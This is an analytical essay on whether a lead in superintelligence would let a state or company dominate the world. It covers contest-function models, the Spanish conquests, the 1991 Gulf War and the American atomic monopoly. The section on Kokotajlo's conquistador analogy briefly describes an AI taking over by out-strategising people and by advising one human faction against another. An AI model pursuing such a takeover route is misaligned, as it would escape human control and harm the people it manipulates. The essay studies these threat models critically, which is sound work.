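# Does superintelligence give its developer world domination? Absolute capability and the gap between nations

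## The claim, the objection and the reply

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. This usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it excludes a program that only wins at chess. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts use the word for anything from AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds to AI that surpasses all of humanity combined. Nobody has built such a system, but policy is already shaped by the belief that the first company or state to build one will be able to dominate the world. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes this belief as a background assumption, often unnamed, in much of the policy work on AI.

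In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also called the winning position a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition of this term as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The definition specifies only the result, not a weapon or a level of intelligence, so the claim that superintelligence would confer such an advantage needs its own argument.

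*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the older companion term, singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a self-enforcing moral code, as well as a world dictatorship. A singleton is an order that an actor holding a decisive strategic advantage might set up. Bostrom thought one could plausibly result if an agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, because the agency could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

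### The claim in steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. The route to domination has four steps, and any of them can fail while the others hold. First, a developer builds superintelligence before anyone else. Second, its lead grows, or at least lasts. Third, the developer, or the state behind it, turns the lead into military or economic superiority. Fourth, it uses that superiority to make its rivals permanently unable to compete.

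Most of the argument concerns how the lead grows. Amadori and colleagues, who call the whole position the "dominance doctrine", trace this growth to the automation of AI research. Once AI systems improve AI, human researchers no longer hold up progress. The rate of progress then depends on the quality of a developer's best system, so the leading developer's advantage grows at an increasing speed. This process is called an intelligence explosion. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, recounts Bostrom's further reasons for expecting followers to struggle to copy the leader. Large human organisations waste effort and leak secrets because their members have their own interests, but the parts of an AI system need not have separate interests. A rival who learns the leader's method also needs time to switch to it.

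Amadori and colleagues list the means by which proponents think a lead could become superiority: missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, massed drone swarms, and automated industry that could produce weapons in enormous quantity. The leader could then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. Some proponents hope for a milder outcome, in which a coalition of democracies gets far enough ahead to press everyone else into a non-proliferation agreement. To explain why a leader would act, *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares it to a nuclear power whose enemy will have the bomb next year. Both have a strong incentive to use their advantage before it expires.

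The four steps also presuppose that the developer controls what it has built. Amadori and colleagues identify this premise as the point on which believers in dominance disagree with those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. If control fails, the developer dominates nobody, however large its lead was.

Mateusz also draws a useful distinction between three claims. The weakest is that some possible AI would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage. A much stronger claim is that the United States can build that AI from its current position, soon enough to justify the investment. The strongest is that racing for it remains the best policy after China has reacted. Advocates of a race tend to argue about the policy and assume the other two claims.

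### Forms of the objection

The objection is that a powerful technology need not make one nation supreme. This can mean at least four things.

They may mean that several states will reach superintelligence at about the same time. Wu argues that AI research draws on shared scientific knowledge, that human organisations keep secrets badly, and that rivals can make progress without stealing anything. The leader may also run into diminishing returns while the followers are still improving quickly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that early writers imagined AI that could rewrite itself from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks, whereas today's large language models need long training runs. If they remain the route to superintelligence, the same progress should take months to years, with several projects making it at once. That makes a decisive lead less likely but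 doesn't rule one out, since one project can still be some way ahead of another.

Or they may mean that capability does not immediately give power. A new weapon takes energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence. Armed forces have to learn to use it, and it may fail the first time they use it in a real conflict. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered in 1938 but which produced a working bomb only in July 1945. Wu argues that rivals have the easier task during such an interval, because they need only enough technology to resist, not to conquer. This is a good argument where defence is easy, but Wu offers it as a general rule with little evidence. Where attack is easier than defence, as may be true of biological weapons, rivals could need more time than the attacker.

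A third meaning is that rivals can deter the leader. A state that would certainly lose a war may still be able to inflict unbearable damage on the winner, chiefly with nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* therefore counts a lead as decisive only if the leader can defeat retaliation, either by destroying the rival's forces or command or by making itself safe from whatever survives. Rivals who expect the leader to gain this ability also have a reason to attack its AI programme early.

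Finally, the leader may not want to rule, or may not accept the harm that taking control would require. Bostrom kept having an advantage separate from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own. The essay's example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity. A terrorist group might accept that many deaths but a democracy would not, so the germ could give only the terrorist group a decisive advantage.

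The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but, in Mateusz's judgement, failed abjectly in all three. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Nobody has imposed anything on them, although any modern state could easily take the island by force. They are safe because outsiders have little to gain from taking it and would find doing so morally unacceptable, as Mateusz partly concedes. The example is therefore good evidence that a technological gap does not automatically produce domination, but weak evidence about what a determined leader could do.

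### The reply that only the gap matters

Defenders of the claim commonly reply that it concerns a state that has superintelligence while the others do not. They agree that if ten states had it, none would be supreme, because what counts is the gap between them. Some formulations include this gap explicitly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes an actor whose AI is "sufficiently more advanced" than its opponent's. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, makes the same point with a historical comparison. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, because the opposition is stronger.

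Wu gave an early and clear statement of the reply in a July 2022 student dissertation about rival AI systems rather than rival states. Wu denies that there must be an "absolute point of decisive capacity" at which an AI becomes dominant. In Wu's view, dominance usually depends on the gap between the forerunner and its rivals. A small lead is usually not enough, and a sufficient lead has to last long enough for the forerunner to use it. Wu's example is the American head start in nuclear weapons, which did not give the United States a dominant position over the Soviet Union.

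Wu, though, was arguing against domination by a single AI. The sentence that defenders of the claim rely on supports the objection equally well, because it changes "superintelligence gives domination" to "a large enough gap gives domination" and leaves open whether the gap will ever be large enough. It also does not address deterrence or a leader with no wish to rule.

### Ratio and difference

Is it true that only the gap matters? Economists have a tool for the question. Contest functions, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe them, give each side's probability of winning as a function of the efforts that the sides put in, and economists apply them to lawsuits, sport and war alike. Let x be the leader's capability, y the rival's, and r the ratio x/y. In the ratio form, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, the leader's chance of winning is

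p = x^m / (x^m + y^m) = r^m / (r^m + 1).

The exponent m measures how decisive superiority is. If the leader is twice as capable as its rival (r = 2), its chance is 67% at m = 1 and 94% at m = 4. In mathematical form, the reply is that multiplying both sides' capability by 1,000 leaves the leader's chance unchanged, because the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

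Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that economists had been neglecting another family of functions, in which the outcome depends on the difference x − y:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y))).

Here k plays the same role as m did before. With k = 1, a leader at 2 has a 73% chance of winning against a rival at 1. If both rise tenfold, to 20 and 10, the leader's chance is over 99.9%, even though the ratio between them is the same.

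| Leader against rival | Ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 4 | Difference form, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 67% | 94% | 73% |
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11 against 10 | 52% | 59% | 73% |

The bottom row shows the reverse effect. Adding the same amount to both sides doesn't change the difference form, but it nearly eliminates the leader's advantage in the ratio form. So each form leaves out absolute capability in a different way, and "the gap" means something different in each.

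Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under close to ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where there are sanctuaries and refuges, where information is poor, and where the victor gets tired or distracted. Conflict between large states looks more like the second case, which counts against the view that absolute capability drops out. But the ratio form is more than a convenient guess, since Jia and colleagues list four kinds of theoretical derivation for the family that includes it. Ewerhart and Sun say in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* that the difference form may be equally plausible, depending on the application. Nobody has data to estimate m or k for a contest involving superintelligence.

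Part of the disagreement is about units. Replacing x and y in the difference form with their logarithms, and setting k = m, gives the ratio form. The answer therefore depends on the scale on which capability translates into force, and on whether k stays fixed as both sides advance. If k fell to a tenth while capabilities rose tenfold, 20 against 10 would again give 73%.

The same ambiguity affects the growth of the lead. Suppose that capability doubles every six months and that the rival is six months behind. The leader stays twice as capable as the rival for as long as that pace holds, even though the difference between them keeps growing. With a constant lead time, the ratio widens only if progress accelerates, which is why an intelligence explosion matters to the ratio form. At one doubling a month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

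Even if the ratio form is right, absolute capability can still affect the outcome by changing m. The formula allows m to differ between armies with rifles and armies with superintelligent planning. To have a 99% chance of winning, a leader needs to be 99 times as capable as its rival at m = 1, but only a little over three times as capable at m = 4. Hirshleifer notes that as m goes to infinity the larger side becomes certain to win, as in the engineer Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of combat. At that limit a 1% lead is as good as a thousandfold lead. If more capable AI makes conflict faster and surprise attacks more complete, m rises, and a gap that was harmless between weak systems becomes decisive between strong ones. m could also fall, because weapons that survive any attack and can always strike back make a numerical advantage worth less. Absolute capability cancels out if the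 outcome depends on the ratio and m does not change with the level of technology, but neither assumption is safe enough to take for granted.

World domination means prevailing over everyone, so a two-sided formula overstates the leader's chance. Tullock stated the ratio form for any number of contestants. Under it, a leader facing five rivals, each half as capable as itself, has a 29% chance of winning at m = 1 and a 76% chance at m = 4. If the five pool their capability against it, its chance at m = 4 drops to between 2% and 3%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar concern in the reading group that KatjaGrace (2014) led in *Superintelligence 7*. Responding to the case of a team with a billion-dollar budget, he observed that a thousandfold rise in its output would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes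 in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

### Domination and lesser prizes

A contest function gives the odds of winning one contest over one prize. Domination requires much more, because it is the power to impose one's will on all rivals on any matter. If a leader had to win ten independent contests, with a 94% chance in each, it would win all ten only about 55% of the time. With a 67% chance in each, it would win all ten less than 2% of the time. Real contests are not independent, since a crushing victory in one may settle the others, but anyone who predicts domination has to show that it would.

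Hirshleifer's p can also be read as the share of the prize each side takes, rather than its probability of taking all of it, and the same distinction applies. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, with k = 0.04. The side that values it less commits nothing and still keeps nearly 7%, while the other takes 93%. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything. Much of international politics consists of arguments over the share that the losing side keeps, and a state that still holds such a share has not been dominated.

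Several lesser forms of power are easy to mistake for domination. Victory is success in a particular war, possibly with great losses. Mateusz imagines a United States that could defeat the whole BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members) but only with sizable losses, and he declines to call this a decisive advantage. Coercion is extracting a particular concession by threat, after which the other side goes on governing itself. Leadership is being the strongest state, with the best negotiating position but a continuing need to compromise. A state that can destroy its rival but would be destroyed in return has a deterrent. According to the EA Forum entry, domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because the dominant power must also be safe from existing and future attacks.

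Four questions follow for any lead, past or imagined. How large was the gap, and was it in technology, output or lead time? How long did it last, compared with the time the leader needed to exploit it? What obstacles to domination remained, such as distance, allies, retaliation, cost or the leader's own reluctance? Did the leader achieve domination, victory, coercion or leadership?

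## Spain in Mexico and Peru, and the Gulf War of 1991

Writers who expect superintelligence to let its developer dominate the world often cite two precedents. In the sixteenth century a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States routed the Iraqi army in Kuwait and lost only a few hundred soldiers. In both cases the side with better weapons won overwhelmingly. But the Spaniards then ruled the empires they defeated, whereas the coalition left the Iraqi government in power.

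### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Daniel Kokotajlo made the case for treating the conquests as precedents in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He is not a historian, and he worked from Wikipedia. By his account, Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. His expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who murdered the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses.

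Superior weapons had not been enough to hold Tenochtitlan. Cortés took shelter in Tlaxcala, whose people were already considering rebellion against the Aztecs, and together they launched a general uprising from there. Meanwhile, smallpox killed many people on all sides. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon and 13 boats, together with 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took the city, a little over two years after the landing.

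Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but a civil war and an epidemic were tearing it apart. Pizarro got a meeting with the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then killed the emperor's retinue with a volley of gunfire and took the emperor hostage. He later murdered the emperor, allied with some Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and they did not fully control the region until 1572.

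Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against a simple model of takeover, in which a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. Christiano's doubt about a small AI team facing the world's militaries fits that model. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and keep others out of its trade. He had succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did. He had help from local allies, but not from plague or civil war. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and cannon were better, but not dramatically so.

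Kokotajlo infers from the three cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He doesn't think the weapons alone would have been enough, and he doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had equipped and trained them and then left. He guesses that the Europeans also had greater strategic and diplomatic skill, because they had experience of conquest and their opponents had never faced such invaders. An AI would lack that experience, but he suggests that superior intelligence might serve the same purpose. The AI could also work through people, by advising one human faction against another.

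Kokotajlo defends himself against the charge of picking convenient examples. He predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that similar stories existed, and he first heard of Afonso when he went looking for one. This is better than choosing three successes from memory, but he was still looking for a success. He asserts that the conquistadors had few failures but doesn't count them.

### Allies, disease and the size of the gap

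Many historians give indigenous allies and disease much of the credit for the Spanish victories. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay emphasized disease, citing Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*. Kokotajlo then read Mann's book and replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled the capital. It also killed Cortés's allies, and he still had to fight a huge army of determined defenders. Peru supports Kokotajlo's argument less well, because the epidemic was already under way when Pizarro arrived. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, a list of what he expected to learn from further reading, Kokotajlo guessed that disease had reduced the number of Inca troops and helped start the civil war. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion.

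Disease may have helped Spain more in keeping its conquests than in making them. Kokotajlo himself suggests that it might have enabled the Spaniards to betray their allies after Tenochtitlan fell, and says that in later colonisation it reduced native populations until they could not compete with the settlers. A leader who has to hold a country against a large, healthy population faces a harder task than Spain did.

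The argument about allies is more damaging. Kokotajlo attributes the alliances to Spanish cunning, which is true of some, but the allies joined because they resented Aztec rule, and Cortés had not created that resentment. Without it he would have had 1,000 men against at least 80,000. The surviving accounts may also flatter the Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. Writers with that aim had little reason to give their allies full credit.

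Kokotajlo calls Spain's technological lead modest because armoured soldiers could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. Measured in time, however, the lead was very large. The Aztecs had no steel armour, horses or guns, and no prospect of producing them during the two-year war. Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence that a small technological gap is enough for conquest. Afonso's campaign is better evidence, but he gained a chain of ports and did not conquer the empires around them.

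The Spaniards came to dominate Mexico and Peru, at least within the region, although they were few, far from home and fighting among themselves. They made up for their small numbers mostly with soldiers from local allies, then broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too. This gives some support to the reply that only the gap in capability matters, because the same steel and guns gave Spain no comparable power over France or England, which also had them.

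### The Gulf War as a picture of a lead

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. *The Victor*, a US Air Force history (Jamieson 2015), dates the war from 17 January to 28 February 1991. The United States and thirty-eight other nations bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a four-day ground campaign.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, that the Coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and that the Iraqis had plenty of time to entrench. Yet the Coalition lost only 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to technology that was better but not godlike, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and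 tank sights that worked at night and in dust. He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would make decades of military progress in that time.

Aschenbrenner's account of the troop numbers is wrong, which matters because his comparison is meant to isolate the effect of technology. American planners estimated that 545,000 Iraqi soldiers were in the theatre, but *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) cites the US Air Force's survey of the air war, which put the figure at no more than 336,000 when the bombing began. The Coalition had 605,000 troops, and later 795,000. Many Iraqi soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned, and the bombing caused more to desert. Two in five had left by the start of the ground war, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates*.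 A 1992 House Armed Services Committee study, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated* (1992), concluded that as few as 183,000 remained to face about 700,000, a ratio of nearly four to one. Aschenbrenner says an attacker normally needs an advantage of three or five to one against entrenched troops.

The "fourth-largest army" is also an exaggeration. Mueller, using the yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, ranks Iraq sixth at best, and lower if reserves aren't counted.

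Aschenbrenner's figures for losses are better supported. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) gives 240 Coalition dead where Aschenbrenner gives 292, an unimportant difference. It also reports that the bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks and left about 2,000, which implies that about 1,850 were destroyed. One American corps destroyed up to 1,350 tanks on the ground. If the two counts don't overlap, they total up to about 3,200, so Aschenbrenner's figure of over 3,000 is plausible.

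Nobody knows how many Iraqi soldiers died. *The Wages of War* (Conetta 2003) estimates 20,000 to 26,000, plus about 3,500 civilians. Conetta estimates that the air war killed 9,000 of the 360,000 troops in the field, based on the average loss of 2.5% that captured Iraqi officers reported. He adds 3,000 to 6,000 deaths at some 2,000 fixed targets, such as airfields and depots, based on little more than an assumption that between 1.5 and 3 people died at each. Ground combat accounts for the remaining 8,000 to 10,500. Mueller thinks probably no more than a few thousand died in total. Aschenbrenner's lower bound agrees with Conetta's, and his upper bound is about twice Conetta's.

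### Technology, skill and Iraqi mistakes

Even with the corrected troop numbers, the Coalition's losses were very low. Biddle calculates fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The most accurate forecast published before the war overestimated losses by a factor of three, and most overestimated them by more than a factor of ten.

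Mueller's explanation is that the Iraqis hardly fought. He thinks their morale had collapsed before the first bomb fell and their leaders had no real strategy. This fits the conscripts at the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but Biddle shows that the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, stayed at its weapons and even counterattacked. The crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. The Coalition also didn't outnumber the defenders everywhere. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a dug-in Iraqi brigade of about equal size and destroyed it in 40 minutes without suffering any casualties.

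Biddle is just as critical of explanations that credit technology alone. The US Marines attacked mainly with 1960s tanks that had none of the US Army's new sights, guns or armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In training battles in the Mojave Desert, American units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks. Biddle argues instead that advanced weapons, Coalition skill and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects.

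His main case is the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops wiped out a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one crew member. The Guard had left its tanks on the surface behind heaps of loose sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and did not stop American shells. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, where thermal sights cannot pick them out. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the brigade. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

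The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, recreated the battle in a computer simulation and reran it under altered conditions. They varied two Iraqi errors: the poor positions and the lack of warning.

| Iraqi defence | American attack | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (as in 1991) | As in 1991 | 2 |
| Good positions, no warning | As in 1991 | 5 |
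| Poor positions, timely warning | As in 1991 | about 2 |
| Good positions, timely warning | As in 1991 | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, timely warning | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Full technology, strung-out formation | over 25 |

With American technology unchanged, correcting both Iraqi errors raises American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70% of the attacking force. Correcting only one hardly helps the Iraqis, because the Americans' technology lets them exploit either error alone. If the Americans advance in a ragged formation, their losses rise more than tenfold, even though they have the same weapons and the Iraqis still make both errors.

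The simulation covers a single battle, and its results are easy to misread. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle explains that the program gives all troops American levels of skill except where the analysts introduce an error. The case with both errors corrected therefore represents soldiers as good as the Americans using Iraqi equipment. An Iraqi army that had only dug better positions and posted better lookouts would have done worse than the simulated one.

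Daryl Press, another analyst of the war, argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough to produce the result. He pointed to lightly equipped Marines who repelled an Iraqi attack at Burqan, and to American tanks that won at close range at Wadi al-Batin. Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were defending, or catching the Iraqis on the move, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, the crews of at least 76 Iraqi tanks defended with little skill, scoring only 4 to 11 hits at point-blank range, but they still knocked out four of the best American tanks.

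Biddle is more convincing than Press on why the losses were so low. But Press asks why the victory was so one-sided, which is closer to the question about domination. A leader bent on conquest might accept losses at the rate Israel suffered in 1967, and few people before the war doubted that the Coalition would win. Biddle's argument is stronger against the idea of a nearly bloodless victory than against the idea of victory itself.

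Biddle's broader hypothesis is that as weapons improve, a given difference in skill produces a more lopsided result, while wars between equally skilled armies stay much the same. This resembles raising the exponent m in the ratio form, with skill as the capability being compared. Superintelligence might give its owner both skill and better weapons, the combination Biddle considers decisive. But a rival with a weaker AI might use it to make its own forces more skilled. When soldiers as skilled as the Americans used the Iraqi equipment in the simulation, the rout became a fight with heavy American losses. The rival's forces would have to be very skilled, though, since a single remaining error in the simulation was enough to bring the rout back. Biddle warns that his conclusions rest on the technology of 1991 and that future weapons could overturn them.

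### Adaptation by opponents

The Coalition's visible victory showed rival states what to prepare for, and they had years to do it, whereas Iraq had only weeks to learn from its mistakes. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the lesson in Chinese military documents was that China's armed services needed to fight jointly. The documents also mentioned the need for better personnel.

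In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger makes a general argument from such adaptation. Weisiger considers a state that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Its AGI could make better decisions than people, but a competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect planner would lose some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a deception, and if the Allies had recognised it sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. The AGI might also have blind spots, which enemies would look for and exploit.

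Weisiger thinks speed would help more, for example in coordinating swarms of drones. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and even simple netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage also becomes the other side's main target, so the leader's advantage would depend partly on how fast its factories could replace losses. Weisiger expects the gap between advanced and backward armies to widen, but expects smaller gains against an advanced army that lacks AGI.

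This argument is strong for opponents who are close in capability, as Russia and Ukraine are, but less so where the gap is too large for the weaker side to adapt in time. Manco Inca's rebels learned to destroy Spanish columns, but by then the Spaniards held the capital. Weisiger also discusses AGI rather than superintelligence, and largely assumes that invention continues at today's pace. If superintelligence could produce new weapons faster than a rival could devise defences against the old ones, adaptation would offer much less protection.

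### Victory without control

The Coalition's military lead over Iraq outlasted the war by at least twelve years, though the ground campaign took only four days. Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the Coalition did not face the strongest obstacle that a leading nation would face today. Even so, it obtained only a victory and a major concession. It forced Iraq out of Kuwait and accepted a ceasefire that left Saddam Hussein's government in place. The Coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait and chose to stop there, so the outcome does not prove that it could have done no more.

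The United States went further in 2003, when it invaded Iraq and overthrew the government. Its army won again on the battlefield. But, as Weisiger observes, the United States ultimately failed to impose its preferred form of government on either Iraq or Afghanistan, and not for lack of military power. According to The National Interest's *America's Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World*, the attempt to solve the political problem left over from 1991 made it much worse. In both countries the obstacles were the population's resistance and the limits of what Americans would spend and do to overcome it.

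Weisiger expects these obstacles to remain after AGI, and perhaps to grow. People who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may resist an occupier more stubbornly. The best reply is that an occupier with superintelligence would not have to persuade anyone. Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator using millions of robotic police and constant surveillance at home, and an occupying power could use the same means abroad. It would then need far fewer of its own soldiers, and fewer local collaborators than Cortés did. The American failure in Iraq is therefore much weaker evidence about occupation by machines than about occupation by human soldiers, if the occupier is willing to use machines in this way.

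## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For a little over four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested its first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Unlike Spain and the Gulf War coalition, whose opponents were much weaker, the United States held its lead over another great power. It did not dominate the Soviet Union in those years, let alone the world, and the Soviets tightened their control of Eastern Europe.

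### The size of the arsenal

The arsenal was small for most of the period. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two bombs for 1945 and 170 for 1949, though the department says it may revise these figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for every year.

| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, higher count | Explosive power, official count (megatons) |
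|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

The blog Nuclear Secrecy describes a September 1945 request by the Army Air Forces for at least 123 atomic bombs, and ideally 466. The United States then had material for one or two. Its stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

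Even these numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Jacob Battle, in a report hosted by West Point, counts only 22 bombers able to carry atomic weapons that year. The Strategic Air Command had the bombers, but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the bombs and gave the Command no access to them. By January 1949 there were more than 120 suitable aircraft and six teams trained to assemble bombs, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Strategic Air Command (1950) reported in an April briefing that half of its 512 aircraft could carry atomic bombs.

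Few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission. He complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The secrecy may have helped the United States, since a rival who couldn't count the bombs might overestimate their number.

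### War plans against the Soviet Union

*The United States Air Force and Atomic Warfare* (1948), a letter from the U.S. Air Force to the Strategic Air Command, argues that American forces could hope to defeat the Soviet Union only by using atomic weapons decisively.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had a bleaker view of such a war. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1947-1949* (Condit 1996), an official history, describes their plans. Every plan began with Soviet aggression, and because Soviet ground forces were much larger, the planners expected to lose Western Europe at the start. Under HALFMOON, the plan of May 1948, allied troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and then retreat to French and Italian ports for evacuation. Meanwhile, American bombers would attack Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and Okinawa.

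TROJAN, which replaced it in January 1949, listed targets in 70 Soviet cities. Destroying them all would take 133 atomic bombs, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. The Joint Chiefs thought the stockpile plus two months of wartime production would be enough, which fits Gartner's numbers better than the official ones. If both series count bombs at the end of the year, two months of production at the average 1949 rate brings Gartner's 110 bombs to about 131, but the official 50 to only about 70. The calculation is rough, since wartime production might have been faster, but it is a reason to take the higher count seriously.

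In May 1949 a committee of officers estimated the effects of TROJAN's first atomic attacks, assuming every bomb reached its target. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) predicted up to 2.7 million deaths and 4 million other casualties. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%, though not permanently, and oil refining would suffer most. The attacks would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population, and they would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East, and would run short of fuel and equipment only later.

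This forecast of Soviet endurance is plausible. The country had just survived a war with Germany that killed about 27 million of its people, ten times as many as the committee estimated the bombing would kill. The committee did expect the bombing to cause a psychological crisis that the Allies could exploit, but only if their armed forces acted promptly. Under the war plans, those forces would be leaving Europe at the time.

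The assumption that every bomb would reach its target was also generous. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, objected that nobody knew enough about Soviet air defences to predict success. He had a stake in this, because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but the Joint Intelligence Committee largely agreed with him. OFFTACKLE, the plan of December 1949, required 292 atomic bombs in the first three months, more than the whole stockpile by either count. A Pentagon study, summarised in Rocky Flats Facts' *America’s Plans for War Against the Soviet Union, 1945-1950*, found OFFTACKLE's bombing programme as a whole infeasible. It estimated that 70 to 85% of the aircraft carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the intended area, and that attacking 80% of the 220 targets would use up a third of the strike force.

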